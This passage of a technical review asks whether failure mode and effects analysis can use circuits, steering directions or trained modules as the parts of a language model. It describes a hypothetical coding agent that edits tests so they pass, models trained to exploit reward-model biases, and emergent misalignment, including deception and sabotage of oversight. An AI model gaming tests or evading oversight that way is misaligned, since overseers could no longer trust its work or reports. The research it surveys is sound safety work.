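Larger networks had more interpretations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem of multiple interpretations. The last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that all these networks are toys and that language models might behave differently.

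Bayat Makou and colleagues tested five real but small language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, on a simple copying task. Given A B C D and later A B C, the model must predict D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from common to rare, and added a mixed control. They then ran an automated search program, ACDC, three times for each model in each of these five conditions. ACDC repeatedly removes the connection whose patching changes the output least.

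The 75 circuits differed, and the ones for rare tokens were systematically larger, but this may not mean that the models handle rare tokens in a special way. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuit also helped with the other bands. The connections common to most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Even repeated searches on the same band gave different circuits. The tests could detect a real difference, as they did in small models that Bayat Makou and colleagues had trained to use two separate rules. The researchers conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits.

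Finding several circuits for the same behaviour is not a problem if the aim is only to predict or control the model, a position Méloux and colleagues consider reasonable. An FMEA needs more, because engineers use its item cell to decide what to repair. If they add a backup for one circuit while the model can route the same computation through another, the row describes a part that the model may not need. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the connections that most runs select, which is similar to the remedy Gerasimov and colleagues found for unstable features.

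### The same task with other inputs

Rewording the prompt can change the circuit much more than rare tokens do. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examines how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also warns that swapping in equivalent examples can yield a substantially different circuit. Given the Pythia experiments, a difference in structure may not be a difference in mechanism, but an analyst would still have to test the circuit from one template on the others before giving those templates a shared row in the FMEA table.

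Li and Subramani (2026) ran a broader test in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with 2 to 4 billion weights. They extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks, including addition, the indirect-object task and school science questions. They defined a task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of its examples, and did this for both whole components (heads and feed-forward blocks) and single neurons. These are the results for one of their two search methods.

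| | Heads and blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks are stable but barely specific to their tasks. Removing the addition circuit damages other tasks about as much as removing their own circuits does. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them feed-forward blocks. Neuron circuits are specific to their task, but few of the neurons recur from one example to the next. Li and Subramani also tried circuits made of sparse autoencoder features in one model, and these behaved much like the neuron circuits.

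The list of parts in a circuit depended more on the search method than on the behaviour being investigated. Two methods applied to the same task gave component circuits with an overlap of only 0.23, on a scale from 0 (no parts in common) to 1 (identical circuits). Under the more consistent method, the circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

Circuits also change while a model is training. In OLMo-2-1B, a model with 1 billion weights, Li and Subramani found that the circuits for different examples of a task shared the most parts within the first 32 billion tokens of pretraining and fewer after that. A circuit found in an early checkpoint is therefore a poor guide to the finished model.

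### Attribution graphs

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to trace circuits in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, one prompt at a time. They built a substitute for the model in which 30 million learned features replace the feed-forward blocks. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features and whose links show how strongly each feature influences others and the output. They then changed the features in the real model to check the graph's predictions.

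One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This experiment is more informative than ablation because it imitates a part that gives a wrong reading. For an FMEA, it traces the effect from part to system very well.

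The method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts its developers tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. By their own account, even those graphs cover a small fraction of what the model does. Error nodes, which nobody can interpret, stand in for whatever the substitute model fails to reproduce. The substitute also copies its attention weights from the original model, so the graphs don't explain why a head attends to one token rather than another, which is the main thing the indirect-object circuit explains. Outside analysts can draw these graphs for popular open-weight models with the library in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), but the same limits apply.

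Lindsey and colleagues also studied a case that resembles the coding agent. They traced a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases of reward models, the networks that score responses in place of human reviewers. One such bias favours following a poem with a rhyme about it, and the model did this about 85 per cent of the time. The researchers found a group of features related to these biases, and inhibiting those features reduced the probability of the model beginning such a rhyme from about 48 to about 12 per cent.

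These features look like a unit that could fill a row of an FMEA, but they were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, so an alarm triggered by them would always be on. They were also not the only cause. When the model showed another learned bias by recommending chocolate as a soup ingredient, most of the influence came from features for ordinary cooking topics, which training had apparently linked directly to chocolate. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so an FMEA would need rows for both routes. Lindsey and colleagues say that parallel routes like these are the norm in the prompts they studied.

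They are cautious about using the method to argue that a model is safe. Finding no problem, they write, would provide only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous, because there is a significant chance that the method would miss the relevant computation. An FMEA calls for the same caution, since an empty cell under a circuit could mean either that the circuit has no further failure modes or that the graph didn't show them.

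### A circuit in the coding agent's worksheet

Suppose a team patches activations in the coding agent at the point where it chooses which file to edit. In the original run, the test expects 366 and the program returns 365. In the corrupted run, the program returns 366 and the test passes. The team finds one group of attention heads that detects the mismatch, another that attends to the file to be edited, and a third that copies the returned value into the edit. The group that selects the file gives the most useful row in the FMEA table.

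| Item | Function | Failure mode | Local effect | System effect | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that select the file | Attend to the file that needs changing | Attend to the test when the program has the bug | The agent opens the test file and overwrites 366 | Invoices that span a leap day come out one day short | Read-only test files; alarm when these heads attend to a test after a mismatch |

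The circuit's row includes the behaviour that worried the company, unlike the row for the "test file" feature. The circuit has an exact boundary, although another search method would probably draw it elsewhere. The team can trace the effects of a failure by patching, as long as it also looks for backup heads, because the agent might keep editing tests even after losing the whole circuit.

The function cell contains a phrase that no patching experiment could establish. The experiments fit "attend to the file where a small edit makes the tests pass" just as well, and under that description the heads worked correctly. The analyst has again taken the function from the requirements on the whole agent. Even those requirements don't help with the other two groups, because the agent also needs to detect mismatches and copy values when it repairs programs properly.

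The list of failure modes is short because the team considered one kind of mistake on one kind of task. If it patches the agent on a test written in another format, the selecting heads may be different, and it would need to check the row again. The team should also be wary of removing the heads as a control. Judging by Li and Subramani's results, a circuit of whole heads and blocks is likely to be needed for many other tasks, so removing it could damage the agent's legitimate work along with its test editing.

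Patching also explains only one token choice at a time, but the agent's edit depends on a long series of tokens and commands, including its decision to run the tests and its response to the result. A team could find a circuit for each of these steps and still not know why the agent favours quick fixes across hundreds of tasks.

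## Behavioural modules as the units

Researchers hope to find behavioural modules, which are parts of a network responsible for broad tendencies such as flattering users, refusing requests or adopting a persona. To look for a habit such as taking quick fixes, they average the network's activations over many responses.

### Finding the direction for a trait

Chen, Arditi and colleagues made the search largely automatic in *Persona Vectors* (2025). As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an analyst needs only a description of the trait in ordinary words. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) follows their recipe for hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear):

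1. Write pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait, and the other just asks for helpful answers.
2. Have the model answer questions under both prompts, and use a second model as a judge to filter the answers.
3. At every layer, average the activations over the answers that show the trait, and separately over those that don't.
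4. Subtract the second average from the first.

For one layer, with D<sup>+</sup> and D<sup>−</sup> as the two sets of answers and h(x) as the mean activation over the tokens of answer x, the result is

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

Researchers steer the model by replacing each activation h at that layer with h + αv. A positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative one should weaken it.

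Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations average (2, 1.5) on flattering answers and (0.5, 1) on plain ones. The difference is v = (1.5, 0.5). The analyst can also use v to score an answer for flattery, by multiplying each activation by the matching number in v and adding the results. The plain average scores 1.25 and the flattering average 3.75. A new answer with activations (1.8, 0.8) scores 3.1, so it looks like flattery. Steering with α = −1 would move its activations to (0.3, 0.3).

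Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried this on 53 traits in two models. In Qwen3-8B, steering could amplify 16 of 19 general traits, including sycophancy and hallucination. It barely moved the nine traits related to agentic work, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, because the models already showed them strongly. An analyst worried about a habit the agent already has would need to subtract the direction, which Zeng and colleagues didn't do systematically. They also didn't steer with random vectors for comparison, so some of the gains may be unrelated to the trait.

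### What else the direction contains

The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets of answers. If the flattering answers are also longer and warmer, v contains length and warmth too. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) extracts a direction from 50 pairs of good and bad answers. Because that direction may also encode content or style, the paper uses it only as a target for tracing circuits.

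One remedy is to keep the words the same. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fed identical answers to Qwen2.5-14B twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. The difference between the two runs then depends on the described speaker. Nadaf found a small group of directions for each of four subject areas. On a scale where 1 means that two groups span the same space, the groups overlapped at 0.513 on average, against 0.0008 for random directions. About 82 per cent of what they had in common lay outside a similar group for writing style. The other 18 per cent is still far more than chance, so even this method doesn't completely separate persona from style.

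The direction may not be unique either. For a small change, steering changes the output scores by roughly αJv, where the matrix J describes how later layers respond to the activations. If Jv<sub>0</sub> = 0 for some other direction v<sub>0</sub>, then v + v<sub>0</sub> has the same effect as v. In the two-neuron layer, if later layers use only the first neuron, (1.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −4) steer the model identically.

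Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, tested this on five traits in two models. Adding a random vector at right angles to the original one changed the trait scores by about 0.12 standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call anything under 0.2 negligible. Directions extracted by two different methods had cosine similarities from −0.54 to 0.32, yet had much the same effect on the output. This second result is weaker than it looks, because two vectors would also have similar effects if neither did much. The algebra still holds, at least for small changes, so an analyst can't tell from a successful steering experiment where the unit ends.

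Traits also interfere with each other. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B along two general traits at once, testing all 171 pairs. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both weakened by more than 20 points out of 100 in the other 40. *PERSONA* (2026) also reports overlaps, for example between "nervous" and "careless", but argues that the side effects remain predictable. That predictability would be enough for an FMEA if it held in ordinary use, but this is doubtful. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and found that many lost much of their effect when the task changed to summarising or writing emails.

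### Two kinds of flattery

"Flattery" may be too broad for one row. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates three behaviours. If a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees despite knowing the answer is 6, that is sycophantic agreement. If the user says 6 and the model agrees, that is genuine agreement. Telling the user they are brilliant is sycophantic praise, whether or not their answer is right.

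They computed a direction for each behaviour from nine sets of simple arithmetic and factual questions. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The direction for praise had little similarity to either at any depth. Steering towards sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, and changed the more affected of the other two behaviours by only 1.0. The separation was less clean in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering that changed praise by 38.8 points changed another behaviour by 7.9.

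Vennemeyer and colleagues also explain why earlier teams could steer "sycophancy" as a single trait. A direction computed from examples of several sycophantic behaviours overlaps with the direction for each one, so steering along it changes them all together. An analyst who saw sycophancy fall after steering could conclude that the network has one sycophancy module when it has at least two.

People don't agree on what counts as sycophancy either. *Sycophantic Praise* (Ye et al., 2026) found that experts consistently recognised unwarranted praise as sycophantic but disagreed about many other possible examples.

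### Emergent misalignment

The best evidence that networks have something like a module for bad character comes from an unexpected result of fine-tuning, the brief further training of a finished model on a small dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers in a survey had failed to predict this effect, which Betley's team called emergent misalignment. When the team presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

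The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20 per cent on eight selected questions, but 6 per cent on the 48 they had registered in advance. The effect is real in both cases, but the 6 per cent figure is fairer because they had picked the eight questions for showing interesting behaviour.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked inside the model for the cause of emergent misalignment. They first widened the training data. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning it on the correct answers did not. The results were similar for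 a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and for the reasoning model o3-mini when they trained it by reinforcement learning with a grader that favoured wrong answers.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer and compared the features' activations before and after fine-tuning. They steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activations had risen most, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment while leaving at least 90 per cent of the answers coherent. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, is typically active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The change in its activation also separated all the misaligned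 models from the aligned ones.

Their explanation is that the model learns many characters in pretraining, including bad ones. A bad character makes wrong answers more likely, so fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens that character, including its other habits. The results are harder to attribute to a single module than this explanation suggests. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Models fine-tuned on insecure code tended to mention wanting control or violating privacy, and models fine-tuned on bad advice tended to give users harmful recommendations. Neither pattern matched the effect of any single feature.

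The hypothetical coding agent is closer to another of their experiments, in which models learned to cheat on real coding tasks. These models scored zero on the main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, and the toxic persona feature was more active in them. An analyst who lists "edits the tests" as a failure should therefore also check for effects outside programming.

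### Replications and their limits

Emergent misalignment is less general than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Three others showed it with one random seed but not with another. It also appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1, their largest model, had learned 93 per cent of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40, before it showed any significant misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided misalignment while keeping at least nine-tenths of the skill.

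Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, from deception to discrimination. To compare behaviours that start from different levels, they expressed each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

Here r and r′ are the rates before and after fine-tuning, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 gives Δ = 0.4. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, Δ ran from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B down to 0.079 in Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. The last two are the newest models, but their low scores don't prove that developers have solved the problem. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method couldn't reach much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability.

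Their more important result for an FMEA is that models with the same score on a misalignment test can behave differently. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. The insecure-code models averaged zero on the eight questions but had become more discriminatory. So "misaligned persona" covers several outcomes, and two analysts who traced its effects in different models would write different FMEA rows.

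Small changes in the data can also create or remove the effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a few good examples seemed to remove it, then traced much of this result to response length. The paper reports only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. In Nadaf's own runs on insecure code, Betley and colleagues' control failed, because the models trained on "educational" code gave misaligned answers at least as often (4.5 to 8.0 per cent) as the others (1.8 to 5.2 per cent).

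Nadaf nevertheless ran the cleanest causal test of whether a persona works as a unit. Removing the shared persona directions from the activations throughout a fine-tune cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the model without fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. But removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the persona and the task seem to use the same part of the network. These figures come from one model of one size.

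### Whether networks divide into modules

A direction found by averaging need not correspond to a separate piece of the network. Two earlier papers, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) and its successor, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan and colleagues, 2021), looked for such pieces in the weights. They treated a network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as links, and used an algorithm to divide the neurons into clusters with little of the total link strength running between them. The researchers compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. In the 2020 experiments, on small networks with their weakest links removed, the trained network often divided more cleanly than all 320 shuffled copies, but the networks were "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

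*Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) also cautions that modularity in graph theory differs from what an engineer means by a functional module, so a cluster of units may not have a function of its own. Csordás and colleagues (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from the function instead. They froze a trained network's weights and trained a mask that keeps or deletes each weight, with a penalty that favours deletion, until the kept weights could perform one subtask. Then they inverted the mask. If the module serves only that subtask, the weights outside it should fail at that subtask and still perform the other one. For the coding agent, the equivalent would be a set of weights whose deletion stops the agent from editing tests but leaves its repairs intact. Li and Subramani's 2026 experiments on circuits made a similar comparison in language models, and whole heads and blocks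 did badly on it.

Finding the right place doesn't guarantee a good repair, either. Many teams had tested whether a network stores a fact in a particular place by editing that place and seeing whether the answer changed. Hase and colleagues (2023) argue in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that a successful edit doesn't show that the place was necessary or the best one to edit. They found better edits elsewhere in the network.

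The search has since moved largely from weights to directions in the activations, but the gap that Hase and colleagues identified is still there. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the weight updates instead of the activations, misalignment stayed at about 27 per cent. Three attempts to edit the persona out of the finished weights also failed. After the most precise one, about 97 per cent of the structure formed again inside the space that Nadaf had cleared. An analyst might therefore trace a habit to a direction and still have nothing to replace. (Other researchers try to build the divisions in during training.)

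### A tendency in the item column

If the company enters the coding agent's habit as a unit, it gets this row:

| Item | Function | Failure mode | System effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency to take quick fixes | | Too strong | The agent takes quick fixes, such as editing tests |

When a behavioural module is the item, the item and the system effect are the same thing described twice. A pressure cooker with a faulty gauge tends to undercook food, but nobody would list that tendency among its parts. It belongs in the effects column, and an analyst who lists it as an item loses the chance to ask what causes it.

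The analyst could instead enter the direction, for example "mean activation of quick fixes minus mean activation of repairs, layer 20". The direction has an exact location and measurable effects, and it may persist through some retraining. Nadaf found that models fine-tuned separately from the same original shared a persona direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 expected by chance. The analyst would have to start again for a different model, since Zeng and colleagues found that steering worked best at layer 20 in one model and layer 15 in the other.

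Refusal is the most promising case because developers want it and can state its function in advance, which is to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The failure modes follow from that function. But developers want this behaviour from the whole model, and the refusal direction has no clear boundary. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) found that steering against hallucination during fine-tuning changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination.

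Agreement poses a different difficulty. In the later layers of the models Vennemeyer and colleagues studied, agreeing with users when they are right and agreeing when they are wrong are separate directions. If a row listed the first as the function and the second as its failure mode, it would record a failure of the wrong part, because the direction for genuine agreement can be working perfectly while the model endorses a wrong sum.

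As with sparse autoencoder features, trait directions are more useful in the controls column. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed wrong answers into the training data in different proportions. The toxic persona feature became more active with only 5 per cent bad data, when the misalignment test still gave zero. That could lower the detection rating for bad training data, a fault that would otherwise go unnoticed until much later. But they selected the feature using models they already knew were misaligned, and they say that looking for an unknown problem would be harder.

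## Training networks to have separable parts

A developer who can't find usable parts in a trained network can try to train a network that has them. The methods differ in how much people decide in advance about what each part does. In some, experts write every part as a readable rule before training, while others only force the network to use few connections, and researchers then have to work out what the parts do.

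### Networks made of rules

In the 2000s, safety engineers proposed "hybrid" networks for jobs in which a wrong output could cause an accident. Developers build one like this:

1. Experts write down what they know about the task as if-then rules. These may be incomplete or partly wrong.
2. An algorithm turns the rules into neurons and weights.
3. Training on data refines the rules and may add new ones.
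4. Another algorithm turns the network back into rules, which the experts read and correct.
5. The corrected rules go back into the network. Later training can adjust them only within limits that the experts have set.

In some versions the rules are fuzzy, meaning a condition can be partly true. A network that controls the heat under a pressure cooker might contain the rule "if the pressure is high, turn the heat down". If "high" begins at 80 kilopascals and is fully true at 100, a pressure of 90 is high to degree 0.5, and the controller turns the heat halfway down. The experts might let later training move the starting point, but only between 75 and 85.

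An analyst can treat each rule much like a mechanical part, because somebody wrote down its purpose before training. Each rule also has few failure modes. Training could add, remove or invert a condition, and an inverted rule would turn the heat down when the pressure is low. In a fuzzy rule, the numbers could also drift. The safety engineers planned a hazard analysis of the experts' first rules, another between rounds of training, and a last one before deployment to decide which later changes to allow. If they found a hazard, they could rewrite the rule or add training data that targeted the hazard.

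This approach comes closest to meeting the five requirements of all the ways to build in separable parts. Its weak point is a rule that training added and nobody intended, but the experts can at least read that rule and compare it with what they want. They can check that the rules describe everything the network does by running both on the same inputs and looking for differences.

The method suits tasks such as fitting a smooth relation between a few measurements. The engineers were willing to certify a network that covered only part of the intended function, as long as that part was safe. But the method requires someone to state the rules, which nobody can do for recognising a pedestrian or repairing an arbitrary program.

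### Concepts inside a layer

In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, Schwalbe and Schels (2020), working at the car-parts supplier Continental, proposed a method that requires less from experts. The experts would only list the concepts a competent network should use, such as digits for reading speed-limit signs. Engineers would then find those concepts in the network's inner layers and, if necessary, retrain the network to represent them properly. Engineers could use the concepts to write requirements like "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian", and software could check whether the network meets them. Engineers could also cut the network at the concept outputs and assess the smaller pieces separately.

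To test whether they could find such concepts, Schwalbe and Schels trained a small network to recognise 15 kinds of German traffic sign, which it did with 98.2 per cent accuracy. They then trained a simple detector on the activations of the network's third layer to locate a particular digit. The detector multiplies the activations in a small window by learned numbers and adds up the results. The window had to cover the whole digit, because a 3 and a 5 have the same lower half.

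The detector's score was the area shared by the predicted and true digit positions, divided by the total area that either covered, so a perfect detector would score 1. For the digit 3, the best average over ten runs was 0.473. A detector trained with the same objective, but without first being trained on single digits, scored only 0.094. A poor score can therefore result from the method used to search for a concept as much as from the network.

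Schwalbe and Schels did not enforce any concepts or cut the network, so they tested only the first step of the proposal. In principle, concepts would give the analyst a function taken from the requirements ("report whether a 3 is present") and a short list of failure modes (a missed digit, a false one, or one in the wrong place). Tracing the effects of these failures is harder, because the later layers may not use the concept.

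Information can also leak through a concept output. Suppose that the later layers of a sign network receive only ten numbers, one for each digit, and that anything above 0.5 means the digit is present. Training might settle on 0.95 for a 3 on a clean sign and 0.65 for a 3 on a dirty one. The output still correctly reports a 3, but it also tells the later layers about dirt, and they may come to depend on that. An analyst could look for leaks in three ways:

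- Round every concept output to 0 or 1. If accuracy falls, the later layers were using something besides the concepts.
- Train a new, small network to predict dirt from the ten numbers alone. If it succeeds, the information is there, whether or not the later layers use it.
- Replace the output for a 3 with the output for a 5 and check that the answer changes from 30 to 50. If it doesn't, the answer is coming from somewhere else.

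### Deciding where a network learns

With gradient routing, the developer decides where in a network certain things are learned but not how the network represents them. Ordinary training shifts each weight w by a small multiple η of its gradient g, the number that sets the direction and size of the adjustment. In the simplest form of routing, the developer multiplies each gradient by a mask m that depends on the training example:

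$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, m \, g$$

Suppose a network has weights A and B, each with a gradient of 0.4 on an example about virology. With a mask of 0 for A and 1 for B, only B changes, although both contributed to the prediction. After many such examples, weights like B should hold most of what the network has learned specifically about virology, and the developer can remove that knowledge by setting those weights to zero.

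In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) first tried this on a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first half of the 32 numbers and 5 to 9 to the second half. To check for leaks, they trained new decoders, which they called certificates, on one half at a time. The certificate for the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every 0 to 4. This is a good test because it can detect information that the network itself may not use. The separation doesn't happen by itself, since a compressor trained on only one group of digits can also encode the other quite well.

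The boundary was less clear in language models. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights and routed the word "California" to a single number in the activations. That number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. They call this absorption, a different effect from feature absorption in sparse autoencoders. It helps when labels are incomplete, because what the model learns from unlabelled examples tends to end up in the same part as what it learns from labelled ones. For an FMEA, it also means that the part has a wider function than the developer assigned to it.

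In their largest model, with 0.7 billion weights, a part meant for virology also did much unrelated work. They routed 20 words related to virology to a small group of neurons, then set those neurons to zero. The model's prediction error rose by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They repaired most of the damage with a little further training on web text, then tried to restore the virology knowledge with two example texts. Afterwards, the error was still 0.18 above its original level on virology but only 0.03 above it on web text.

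### Measuring the leak

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and found a way to measure leakage. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and routed the Spanish to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each block. They left some Spanish stories unlabelled to imitate a classifier that misses some of the Spanish. They then deleted the heads and neurons set aside for Spanish and compared the model's remaining ability in Spanish with that of ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish.

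In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish went unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, so the leakage was

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0067$$

If the developers had filtered out the labelled Spanish and trained on the rest, leakage would have been 1 by definition. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. An analyst could use leakage to rate how often learning ends up outside its assigned part. No unit found after training has allowed such a rating.

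A harder test is whether the removed ability comes back easily. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, routing biology to a small part of it, then deleted that part. The model needed 350 steps of further training to relearn biology, the same as a model that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects. After a standard method for removing knowledge from a trained model, recovery took only 50 steps. The routing method carried a penalty of about 5 or 6 per cent of the training compute. These are small models, and the tests measured how well they predict text, not whether they can do dangerous biology.

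Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, scaled the approach to 5 billion weights. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to every feed-forward block for each sensitive subject, so a developer can switch virology off for the public and on for a vetted laboratory. In their main experiment the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Switching modules off left the model with much the same abilities as a separate model trained without the corresponding data, and this held from 50 million weights to 5 billion. Roland and colleagues call the research preliminary, and Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not used the method in its production models.

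A model can retain some skill in a subject after the module for that subject is switched off. In a smaller test on children's stories, each model's skill was measured as the share of the ordinary model's training that would have produced it. For stories about alien encounters, with that module on, the figure was 0.99. For stories about deadlines, with that module off, it was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without such stories. The shared part of the network can write a passable story about a deadline because it was trained on many other stories. The module's function is therefore closer to adding what is special about deadlines than to handling deadlines as a whole.

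Gradient routing gives the analyst a part with an exact boundary and a function stated before training, at least as labelled examples. Because the developer chooses the part's location, it stays in the same place after retraining, which answers much of Salay and colleagues' objection. The effects of removing the part are also easier to trace than in an ordinary network. While the model trains on general text, GRAM sometimes activates a random module and otherwise keeps all modules off, so the model learns to work with or without an active module.

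### Networks with few connections

Weight-sparse training limits the connections in a network without assigning functions to its parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually tightening the limit until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. With so few connections per neuron, it is harder for the network to spread one concept over many neurons.

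They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right kind of quotation mark to close a string. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same overall skill. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.

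Gao and colleagues checked that the circuits could do their tasks with everything else in the network fixed at its average value, and that removing the circuits badly damaged performance. Neither check shows that a part does nothing else. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. An analyst would have to explain the other 32 before giving the components a single function. When Gao and colleagues looked at the nodes' behaviour on all the training data, only some of them had one clear meaning.

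Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict a failure mode, as one would in an FMEA. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. Suppose the model closes two lists when the average is above 0.05. Two brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so it closes both lists. In a text of 100 tokens, the same two brackets give 0.02, and it closes only one. As predicted, long lists caused this mistake, even in ordinary models of similar skill.

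Only some of the surviving weights have a clear role. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero, found the places in a text where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program describing those places. They counted a description as correct only if, on new text, restoring the weight in the described places undid at least 75 per cent of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25 per cent. By their strictest test, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights passed in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6 per cent in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary models. The descriptions identify when a weight matters but don't fully explain its function.

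Weight sparsity gives an analyst clearer boundaries and effects, but researchers still have to infer what goes in the function cell, because the designers control only the number of connections. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability, and they don't expect such models ever to match the best ones. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult. Gao and colleagues also tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that changes to a readable part of the first would carry over to the second. This worked in one small test and partly in another.

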